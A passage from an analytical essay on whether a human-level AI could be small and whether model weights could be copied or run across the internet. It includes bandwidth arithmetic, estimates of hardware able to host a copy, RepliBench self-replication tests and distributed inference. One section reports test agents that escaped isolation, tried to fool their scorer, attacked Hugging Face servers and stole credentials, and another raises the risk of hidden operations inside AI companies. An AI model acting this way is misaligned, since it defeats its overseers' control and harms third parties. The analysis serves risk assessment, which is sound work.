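The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). After 010101, the short program that repeats 01 has far more weight than the longer programs that print 010101 and then something else.

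This method, called Solomonoff induction, learns quickly. If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), because that program always matches what has appeared so far. M(x) starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least half each time the method predicts the wrong symbol. The method can therefore make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, whose definition also fits on about one line, extends the idea from prediction to action. It weights the programs that could be generating an agent's observations and rewards by the same rule, then selects the action with the highest expected total reward.

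No computer can run either of them. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually output the observed data, and no procedure can determine this for all programs.

Computable versions can also be short, but they are extremely slow. Shane Legg describes one in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then predicts with the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols so far. Given enough data, it learns any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to calculate, for all large n. That covers practically any sequence that a real computer could generate.

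After 50 symbols, however, this predictor needs up to 2^102 (about 5 × 10^30) steps to predict the next one. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would take up to about 160,000 years. Real systems need shortcuts to be useful, and these take up space, either as more elaborate code or as stored results. If there is a large minimum size for human-level software, it must come from the need to work at a reasonable speed and learn from a reasonable amount of data.

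### Legg's theorem

The same paper proves that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more, which seems to support premise 4. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each symbol the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a very simple predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

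| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, which is easy for most other predictors but defeats this one at every step.

A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, whose length, c, is the same for every predictor, so the sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's complexity plus c. If the predictor's complexity were less than n − c, the sequence's complexity would be less than n, and the predictor would have to be able to learn it. But the predictor gets every symbol wrong, so its complexity must be at least n − c.

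This argument does not apply to Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute its predictions and reverse them. The limit is nearly exact for computable predictors, since Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn all the sequences.

Human-level ability doesn't include learning every sequence with a complexity of even tens of thousands of bits. A program of a few kilobytes can use a modern cipher to turn a 256-bit key into an enormously long stream of bits. Without the key, nobody knows how to predict the next bit better than by chance in any practical amount of time. Software that could learn every sequence of complexity up to 8 trillion bits would have to take up about a terabyte, but human-level software doesn't need that ability.

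Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. One of Legg's lemmas uses a predictor that always guesses 0, which learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex the beginning. A more useful example is a random block of a billion bits that repeats forever. This sequence has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a few lines of code can learn it by storing the block from the data and checking whether earlier symbols have started to recur. The stored block takes up 125 MB, so a learner with very short code may still need a lot of storage for what it learns.

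The theorem still partly applies when running time is limited. A program that runs a fast predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction is nearly as fast as the predictor, so for every fast predictor there is a quickly generated sequence that defeats it. But most of what people learn to do at work is not designed to defeat a particular predictor.

The theorem therefore does not imply that human-level software must take up terabytes. Researchers are also unlikely to be able to prove which short programs are powerful. Legg proves that, in any given formal system, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He puts that value at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

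### The genome argument

Biology offers an example of a compact learner. A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA, and each is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes, or 775 MB.

Each person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information. Kimi K3's file is about 2,000 times as large as the genome, and the genome describes the whole body, not just the brain.

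The genome's real information content is probably lower. Freitas and Merkle point out that the genome is highly repetitive, with one short sequence appearing some 300,000 times. They suggest it might compress a hundredfold, to under 100 million bits (12.5 MB), if the regions that don't code for proteins contribute almost nothing. This estimate may be too low, because some of those regions control when genes switch on.

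Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the design of the whole brain fits in the genome. He also believes that the cortex is a more or less uniform learning system that starts out in a random state, but the argument about the genome doesn't depend on that view. The same brain design, with little evolution since the split from chimpanzees, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. None of these existed when the design evolved, so the genome can't contain instructions for them.

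The genome's 775 MB is not a strict upper limit on the size of a digital version, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A fertilised egg also contains proteins, membranes and chemical marks on the DNA, and the laws of physics determine how each protein folds, so the genome doesn't have to describe the folding. In the terms used above, 775 MB is the length of a program for a particular machine, and the description of that machine might be long. However, the cell's machinery probably doesn't contain thousands of gigabytes of information about how to think, since the genome itself specifies most of it and much of it is common to all animals. Software would also only need to learn in a way similar to a brain's, without imitating a cell.

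The genome describes only the learner, and a newborn baby can't do an adult's job. An adult's knowledge may take up anywhere from about 0.1 GB to the 100 GB that Byrnes allows. Even the genome plus 100 GB is less than a tenth the size of K3's file. Someone could copy only the learner, but it would then need the equivalent of a childhood and an education before it was useful.

Such a program may also be very hard to find. Freitas and Merkle note that the first living things may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and that human-level intelligence took more than 3.5 billion years longer. A program's length doesn't show how much work it takes to discover, just as a short proof can take mathematicians centuries to find. Engineers might need less time than evolution did, because they can aim for intelligence and study the brains that evolution produced. The difficulty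 of the search is a reason to doubt that anyone will write such a program soon, but not that one could exist.

### Short learners that need long training

AI developers already have short learning programs. Karpathy's 200-line script, for example, is about 20 kilobytes, far smaller than the genome. But a model trained this way needs enormous amounts of data and computation to become capable.

People learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in twenty years. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 70,000 times as many. The comparison is not entirely fair because people also learn from sight, touch and action, but these can hardly account for all of the difference.

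In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that raising a child to be a competent engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as that engineer's brain uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites a corresponding ratio of several hundred million from Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have extrapolated it from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. He doubts that most of it is due to spare capacity in the brain, though some people think the brain has far more capacity than twenty years of experience can fill, and that humans would keep learning for millions of years if they lived long enough.

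The genome argument is good evidence that a short learning program can reach human level with a human amount of experience, but nobody has the code for such a program. The short learning programs that developers have are less efficient, so they need more data and computation, and they produce a large weights file.

### How small a machine could be

The smallest estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably write a program that matched a person, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though the program might have poorer fine motor control. He said human programmers might eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether coming close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

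Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims, and he doubts the one about the 286, a chip that can address at most 16 MB of memory. He suspects that the world is too complicated for anything to act like a person with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge as needed. The estimates of human memory support him, since even the lowest, Minsky's 40 MB from 1968, is more than twice what the chip can address. A hard drive could hold the rest, but reading from it would make the machine even slower.

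Another objection is that a 286 is too slow to process video in real time, but this is easier to get around than the shortage of memory. Intel's fastest version ran at 12.5 million cycles a second, which leaves about five cycles per pixel for video of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second. A single multiplication takes more than that. However, a program could look at a coarse sample of each frame and then examine only the areas that matter, much as people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze.

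Byrnes's own estimate is far less extreme. He gives a 75 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85 percent chance that a PC on sale in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than the one used here. He also assumes that engineers have had about three years to improve the software after the method becomes widely known.

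He treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and counts one arithmetic operation for each. The RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. He thinks the brain figure is generous, because reproducing what a machine does can take much less work than simulating its parts. For example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a computer a thousand times as fast, but less exact imitations had run its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

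Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. The card can read 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through Byrnes's original 10 GB of knowledge a hundred times a second. When he raised that limit to 100 GB, he kept the 75 percent figure, although the card has only 24 GB of memory. He argues that most memories are dormant at any moment, which is why people often need a reminder before they recall something. A PC could then keep most of the knowledge on its drive, but only if each thought needed little of it.

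Others expect a human-level system to need much more hardware. Commenters on the post argue that a graphics card would run a brain-like network inefficiently, because the card handles dense grids of numbers well and such a network has relatively few connections. One of them, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, estimates that one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses would take up 68 TB and need about 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips, costing roughly $24 million. Byrnes replies that this assumes software has to copy the brain synapse by synapse. If the engineer is right, a human-level system would still fit on the 122.88 TB drive described earlier, but only a large organisation could run it at full speed.

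Forecasters on the site Metaculus also gave a much higher estimate when Byrnes wrote his post in early 2023. The median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 operations a second for a system that matches people, five years after the first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that many of the forecasters assumed the algorithms would not improve in any important way.

| Source | Smallest sufficient machine |
|---|---|
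| Yudkowsky, for software written by a superintelligence | A 286, with up to 16 MB of memory |
| Yudkowsky, for software written by people | Possibly a home computer from 1995 |
| Byrnes, with 75 percent confidence | One gaming PC from 2023 |
| Commenter on Byrnes's post | About 960 data-centre chips |
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3,600 RTX 4090 cards |

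Yudkowsky rejects estimates based on the brain altogether. In a conversation from late 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discuss his view that anyone who knew how the first human-level AI worked would stop using biology to guess its computing needs. Yudkowsky compares this with energy use, where people know in detail how brains and computers use power, and the two amounts are so different that neither helps to estimate the other. Ngo answers that studying the details of human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky says he has specific ideas for building such a system but is reluctant to reveal them, so nobody else can check whether they would need as little computing power as he thinks.

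Byrnes quotes a related point that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made in 2018. Christiano said that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any person at chess, and he thought it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science, could do science much better than people. He also said that nobody knew how much harder science is than chess.

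### The dispute over a small core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes goes further and argues that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with computation and engineering effort. He expects that once researchers find the core, tens of thousands of groups and individuals will be able to train such systems, far too many for governments to control by watching large data centres.

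The claim about training is harder to accept than the one about running. Twenty years at 10^14 operations a second is about 6 × 10^22 operations, which would take an RTX 4090 roughly 24 years. So training on a single card would be practical only if the software needed much less computation than the brain, as Byrnes believes.

He expects some readers to object that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He answers that people have overlooked simple and profitable ideas before, such as putting wheels on suitcases. His main evidence that important learning methods remain undiscovered is the human cortex, since nobody can yet explain how it works.

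Some readers replied that researchers may already know the essentials of what the cortex does without realising it. They noted that several very different network designs perform about as well as the standard one but not much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Others thought that the brain's method might consist of many details that people will discover gradually, or that the missing ingredient could be an addition to language models instead of a replacement. If the first group is right, much smaller systems may depend on better data and training, since there would be no hidden algorithm to use instead.

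Another reply was that the success of language models is the main reason to expect human-level AI soon. If they fall short, a better method could take decades to find, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its basic algorithm. This is an objection to Byrnes's timing, which he puts at 5 to 25 years. A small human-level program may still be possible, but anyone who wants one today has to start from the existing large models.

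## Copying a model over the internet

Since nobody has written a short human-level program, copying a capable system today means moving a large weights file. This can be done over the internet, contrary to the first half of the argument's conclusion. A 1.5-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3, takes around a day and a half to download on an ordinary home connection and 20 minutes on a fast one. A bigger obstacle is that few machines could run the copy at a useful speed.

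### How long the transfer takes

Network speeds are given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the first step is to multiply the file size by eight. Then

time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed

A 1.5 TB file contains 12 trillion bits, so copying it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second takes 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. The table gives times for this file and two smaller ones, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (290 GB) and Qwen 3.8 27B (15 GB).

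| Connection speed | 15 GB | 290 GB | 1.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 Mbit/s | 51 minutes | 17 hours | 3.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 20 minutes | 6.4 hours | 33 hours |
| 425 Mbit/s | 5 minutes | 1.5 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 39 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 12 seconds | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

Typical home connections are close to the second row. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* (2026) gives median download speeds of 92 Mbit/s on desktop computers and 48 on mobile devices. ISPreview's *SpeedOfMe Ranks UK 14th Fastest in World for Broadband Speeds* (2026) reports a British median of 82.8 Mbit/s from the same survey, at which the largest file would take 40 hours to download. Some countries are much faster. *List of countries by Internet connection speeds*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, gives March 2026 medians for fixed broadband of 425 Mbit/s in Singapore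 and 352 in France, from the testing service Speedtest. Both services measure only connections that people chose to test, so these may not be the true national medians.

A transfer can't go faster than the sender's upload speed. The median desktop upload speed in SpeedOf.Me's data is 39 Mbit/s, so sending the largest file from a typical home would take more than three and a half days.

Servers in data centres commonly have network connections of 10 to 100 Gbit/s, though they may share a slower link to the internet. At 100 Gbit/s, the network could deliver a 1.5 TB file in two minutes, which is faster than most drives can read it. A solid-state drive that reads 7 GB a second takes three and a half minutes, and a hard drive that reads 0.25 GB a second takes an hour and 40 minutes.

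### Files of this size already move

The people who ran K3 on a laptop, a workstation and two servers all started from copies of the published weights. Many people have also downloaded DeepSeek-R1, whose original version takes up 720 GB. A week after its release in January 2025, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that people had downloaded modified versions of R1 2.5 million times, five times as often as the original. That implies about half a million downloads of the original, but Hugging Face counts a download when someone requests certain small files, such as a model's settings, so the number of complete copies was probably much lower.

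Weights have also spread against their owner's wishes. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. With BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so no single computer has to supply every copy. The four LLaMA models had about 118 billion parameters in total, or 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes about five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s.

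Meta asked websites to remove copies and download tools, but it could not recall the copies that people already had. Within days a programmer ran the smallest model on a laptop. K3's file is less than seven times as large as the whole LLaMA collection, so its size would not prevent a similar leak. The LLaMA case is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to take a closed model's weights, because Meta had already sent LLaMA to many people outside the company.

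### Why a model does not spread like a worm

Computer worms spread much faster because they are tiny. Freitas and Merkle say that worms and viruses are typically a few kilobytes, and that the simplest known self-copying programs are 16 to 808 bits long. They argue that adding an AI to such a program would make it far more complex, so early replicators probably wouldn't contain one.

Slammer, a worm that appeared in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, and K3's file is about 4 billion times as large. The number of machines infected with Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached at least 75,000, with most infected within ten minutes. The worm could infect only machines with a particular flaw in Microsoft's database software, but it needed no special hardware.

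At 1 Gbit/s, sending one copy of a 1.5 TB file takes 3.3 hours. If every copy immediately began sending another, the number of copies could double every 3.3 hours. After 17 doublings, or about two and a half days, there would be 131,000 copies. That is very slow compared with the Slammer worm, but it would still be alarming. The calculation assumes that every copy arrives on a machine that can run it, which is much harder to achieve than the assumed bandwidth.

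Any computer with a 2 TB drive can store a backup of K3, but an ordinary laptop would run it at less than one token a second. A worm would not have infected 75,000 machines in an afternoon if each copy had needed a rack of specialised chips to run.

### How many machines could run a copy

Running K3 at full speed takes a group of accelerators with roughly 2 TB of combined memory. Nobody publishes a count of such groups, but chip sales allow a rough estimate.

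In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, and memory in Nvidia's newer chips has increased roughly in proportion to speed. Assuming 80 GB for each H100's worth of computing power, the chips have 15 million × 80 GB, or 1.2 billion GB, of memory in total. At 2,000 GB per copy, they could hold about 600,000 copies of K3.

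Nvidia's own figures give a similar result. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped about 4 million processors of its Hopper generation and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia counts each Blackwell chip as two processors, so the 6 million are about 3 million chips. At 80 GB for each Hopper chip and 190 GB for each Blackwell, these chips have enough memory for about 445,000 copies, not counting other companies' chips.

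Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some of the chips have less memory than assumed, some are no longer in use, and others are in machines without fast connections to one another. But companies have also installed many more chips since the end of 2025.

Far fewer of these machines would be available to an unwanted copy. A small number of large companies own most of the chips and keep them busy with paid work, so they would have reason to notice if some of the chips stopped doing that work. Cloud companies rent out such machines, but a copy would need an account and enough money to keep paying.

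Slower destinations are more numerous. Many ordinary servers can hold 1.5 TB or more of standard memory, and with that much installed they could probably run K3 at a few tokens a second, like the workstation described earlier. Manufacturers ship more than ten million servers a year. If 1 percent of them had that much memory, which is a guess, that would add more than 100,000 possible destinations a year.

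Many more machines can run small models. Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In 2025, around 2 percent of the computers in hardware surveys by the online game store Steam had a card with that much memory. Steam has reported 132 million monthly users, so if the surveys are representative, between 2 and 3 million of them have such a card. Epoch's measurements suggest that models that run on a single consumer card match the ability of frontier models after 6 to 12 months on average. If that continues, the number of machines able to run a system of a given ability will rise from hundreds of thousands to millions within about a year after that ability first appears.

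Software can download a small model without the user's knowledge. Jaanus mentions that Google's Chrome browser did this with Gemini Nano, a 4 GB model. Somebody noticed and published the findings, but only after the files were on users' computers.

### Acting on other machines without moving

People say a model is "spreading" when someone, or the model itself, copies its weights to another machine and runs them there. They also use the word when the model sends commands to other computers over the network while its weights stay where they are.

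The second kind needs almost no bandwidth. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bytes of text in that time, or 35 MB a day, which is less than a forty-thousandth the size of K3's file. The remote machine only has to carry out the model's commands, so it doesn't need an accelerator. The model's size therefore offers no protection against this kind of spreading, but the developer can still stop it by switching off the machines that run the model.

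An incident in July 2026 was of the second kind. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

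According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded some private data and four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of this within 13 hours. One of the files they took was 731 MB, which would take about a minute to transfer over a 100 Mbit/s connection. The models kept running on OpenAI's side, and only commands, small programs and results went back and forth.

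OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes the findings, does not mention any copying of model weights, and the technical report describes thefts only of credentials, data and code. Wijk and colleagues cannot independently determine whether weights were copied, because their investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach.

Since the weights seem to have stayed on OpenAI's machines, the company could stop the agents. It began halting the tests on 19 July, blocked them entirely the next day, and by 23 July had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights. Six days later it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Switching off OpenAI's machines would not have stopped a working copy on someone else's servers.

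The agents also had plenty of time. They regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led to the shutdown on 19 July. Even a 100 Mbit/s connection can carry nearly 12 TB in eleven days. To copy the weights, however, the agents would first have needed access to them, and nothing in these reports suggests that they tried. Developers restrict outbound traffic from the machines that hold weights, and OpenAI has tightened its controls since the incident.

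A model may be able to escape its developer's control without leaving the company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, worries that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to do this within six months. Her forecast assumes that agents would pursue longer-term aims than they did in July. An AI company already has the weights and the hardware to run them, so agents running a hidden copy there would not have to transfer the weights over the internet or search for a suitable machine.

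### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves without help. *RepliBench* describes the 86 tasks it uses, which fall into 20 groups and cover four stages: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The tests run in closed environments, often with simulated versions of services such as payment companies. AISI tests the stages separately and has not measured whether a model can complete the whole process.

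Scores have risen quickly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives results for 11 of the 20 groups, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages, which are setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

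An agent that scores 60 percent on separate tasks has much less than a 60 percent chance of completing the whole process. If the process has four stages and the agent has a 60 percent chance at each, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time. But a failure matters less when many agents can try. Ten independent attempts would give about a 75 percent chance of at least one success, unless an early failure alerts the defenders.

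Open-weight models remove one of the four stages, obtaining the weights, because their weights are already public. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so keeping weights secret gives only temporary protection at any given level of ability. A model would still need to obtain machines, which models in AISI's tests were fairly good at, and to set up a copy and keep it running, which those models were worst at.

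AISI's judgement covers models released up to October 2025. The July incident suggests that this judgement may now be too reassuring about the later stages, since the agents gained control of another company's real servers and kept sending them commands. However, the agents had large computing budgets, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off. The servers also only had to run small programs, whereas a copy of the model would have needed servers with enough fast memory and someone to keep supplying the power.

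## Running one system across many computers

Few machines can hold all of Kimi K3, but many could each hold a piece of it. Futurists were already arguing in 2001 about whether an AI could run in pieces over the internet. In the thread *AI over the Internet* on the Extropians mailing list, James Rogers (2001) wrote that this would make an AI less capable. Adding machines speeds up a distributed system only to a point, after which performance falls. With slow links, that point comes at a smaller number of machines, and he thought that "AI on the Internet would peak very early indeed", which would give an AI that understood this little reason to spread.

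Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) replied that an AI could reorganise its thinking to suit the network, sending out independent pieces of work and collecting the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest fast thought would be no bigger than before, but it could also have "large but very slow thoughts, or a huge number of small and fast thoughts". He described the difficulty with a ratio, S, of the time a message takes to the time one processing step takes. He put S at about 1 for the brain. It is far larger on the internet, since a chip running at 2.5 billion cycles a second completes 75 million cycles during a 30-millisecond message delay. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said it did not show how much efficiency an AI would lose at the level of thinking.

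The next day Yudkowsky conceded that the internet would be unsuitable for thoughts in which any operation may suddenly need the result of any other. He said an AI would keep those in one place and distribute the rest. Rogers answered in June that the part kept in one place would then limit the speed of the whole system, as Amdahl's law describes. If a tenth of the work has to stay on one machine, the system can become at most ten times as fast, however many machines share the rest. He thought any AI would need strong interdependence among its data, although he expected its core to take fewer than 50,000 lines of code.

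Another contributor to the thread thought nobody could yet know who was right, but saw a problem with Yudkowsky's position. An AI might need the internet's computing power to become intelligent enough to redesign itself to run on the internet. It could avoid this problem if it were exceptional only at designing software.

Language models now make it possible to quantify the disagreement. They have the interdependence Rogers expected, because each layer depends on the output of the previous layer and each token depends on the previous token.

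### Two ways to split a model

Suppose 63 gaming PCs, each with 24 GB of graphics memory, together hold a 1.5 TB model, and a message takes 30 milliseconds to get from one PC to another.

The simpler method is to split the model by layers. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs them, and sends the resulting list of numbers to the next machine. The last machine picks the token and sends it back to the first. Each token therefore takes 63 trips:

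63 × 0.03 seconds = 1.9 seconds

The alternative is to split within layers, so that every machine holds a slice of each one. All the machines work on the same layer at once, but each gets only part of the answer. They have to exchange these partial results and add them up before they can continue, typically twice per layer. For a model with 60 layers, the delay per token is

60 × 2 × 0.03 seconds = 3.6 seconds

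This is a minimum, because it assumes that every machine can send its results to the other 62 almost instantly. With lists as long as K3's, each machine must send about 0.9 MB per exchange, which takes more than 30 milliseconds on any connection slower than about 240 Mbit/s. The machines could send less data if each added up one portion of the results and sent out the total, but every exchange would then take two trips, raising the time to 7.2 seconds per token. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, consider splitting within layers unsuitable for the internet and use it only among chips in the same machine.

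Splitting by layers needs very little bandwidth. The 7,168 numbers that K3 uses for a token take about 14 KB at 16 bits each. A 100 Mbit/s connection sends that in about a millisecond, so a faster connection would barely reduce the 30 milliseconds. The calculations don't take long either. Graphics cards that read 1,000 GB a second would need 0.06 to 0.14 seconds in total to read K3's active parameters.

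The 63 PCs would therefore generate about half a token per second, no faster than the laptop that ran K3 from its own drive. K3 itself would be slower still. Each of its layers takes up about 17 GB, so a 24 GB card can hold only one, and the model would need a chain of 93 machines, with a delay of 2.8 seconds per token. At that speed, a 25-token sentence would take a little over a minute, not the hours in the argument Jaanus describes.

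### What Petals measured

In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this kind of splitting with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. They first ran two models, each on three servers, and artificially varied the network conditions. The table gives tokens per second for a single text.

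| Bandwidth and round-trip delay | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 | 1.66 |
| 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 | 1.23 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth had almost no effect on speed, but the longer delay reduced it by a quarter to a third, adding about 0.2 seconds per token for both models. This matches the expected delay from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each (from the user to the first server, on to the second and third, and back).

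They also ran BLOOM on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, some of them privately owned, with connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. It wrote 0.83 tokens a second. They calculated that a single graphics card fetching the parameters from main memory could write at most 0.18. Splitting a model over the internet can therefore be faster than running it on one machine that is too small for it, though this depends on the machine. K3 runs about as fast on the laptop as it would on the 63 PCs because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, whereas BLOOM uses all of them.

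### Getting more from the same network

While one PC in the chain processes a token for one conversation, the other 62 can process tokens for others. A home connection that uploads 39 Mbit/s could send about 340 packets of K3's size per second, so the chain could in principle produce about 340 tokens per second in total if it had enough memory for all the key-value caches. Each conversation would still advance by only half a token per second.

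Chen and colleagues built BloomBee for bulk work of this kind. It produced 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as Petals, when running a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on three machines with links limited to 20 Mbit/s. That total was spread over 32 simultaneous requests, so each received about two tokens a second. The test slowed the links within a single cluster, so it may leave out most of the delay that real distances add. When Chen and colleagues ran Petals on machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, communication took 57 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent in a data centre.

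Bandwidth matters more when a system handles many requests together. The data for 32 requests was 416 KB per trip, which takes about 170 milliseconds to send at 20 Mbit/s. BloomBee compresses this data by about a quarter without changing any value, and sends half the batch while the machine computes the other half. Together these raised its output by 76 percent at 20 Mbit/s.

Drafting several tokens at once (speculative decoding) also speeds up each individual conversation. However, every machine then has to send on a packet for each guess, including the wrong ones. If computing time is left out, the formula that Chen and colleagues give for when drafting helps becomes

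bandwidth > B × (N − a) × D ÷ ((a − 1) × t)

B is the number of requests in the batch, N the number of candidate tokens sent for each request, a the average number of tokens gained per pass, D the size of one token's packet, and t the delay per trip. If K3 sends 8 candidates and gains 4.7 tokens per pass, as it did on code, drafting speeds up a single conversation on any connection faster than about 3.4 Mbit/s. With drafting over 100 Mbit/s links, the 63 PCs would generate nearly 2 tokens a second instead of half a token. For drafting to help a batch of 32 requests, the connection must be faster than about 109 Mbit/s. In BloomBee's tests with 32 requests, drafting was the best choice only at 45 Gbit/s, probably in part because delays within a cluster are so short that drafting saves little time.

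Shorter distances also speed up every conversation. If the 63 PCs were all in one city and a message took 5 milliseconds, the delay would fall from 1.9 seconds per token to 0.3. *Parallax* (2025) describes a prototype that measures the current delays between machines and uses them to choose a chain of machines for each request.

Using fewer, larger machines helps even more. Four of the largest Mac Studios have enough memory for K3, and at 30 milliseconds a trip, sending data between them would add only 0.12 seconds per token. Including the time to read the parameters, they could generate roughly 3 to 5 tokens a second from four different cities, about the pace of a fast typist. BloomBee's planner uses the same idea and leaves out machines that would slow the chain down. In one test it moved the key-value cache to ordinary memory, which let two graphics cards replace three and raised output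 by 22 percent on the slowest links.

People can also split a model for privacy rather than because of its size. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model between a device the user trusts and a cloud server the user doesn't.

### When machines drop out

A chain stops if any machine in it fails, and the failed machine's part of the key-value cache is lost. If each of the 63 PCs fails once a day on average, one fails about every 23 minutes. At 1.9 seconds per token, K3 would take more than five hours to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 14 machines would fail in that time. If it had to start again after each failure, it would almost never finish.

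In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. If a server disappears, the user's computer sends that record to another server with the same layers, which rebuilds the missing cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model generating 1,024 tokens through four stages.

| Chance that a transfer fails | Starting again after a failure | Petals |
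|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 tokens/s | 10.7 tokens/s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 tokens/s | 7.76 tokens/s |
| 1 in 100 | Not finished after an hour | 2.17 tokens/s |

The method needs spare machines that already hold the right layers, because downloading 24 GB to a replacement at 100 Mbit/s would take 32 minutes, longer than the average time between failures. Running the 63-machine chain would therefore require well over 63 machines.

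### Training over the internet

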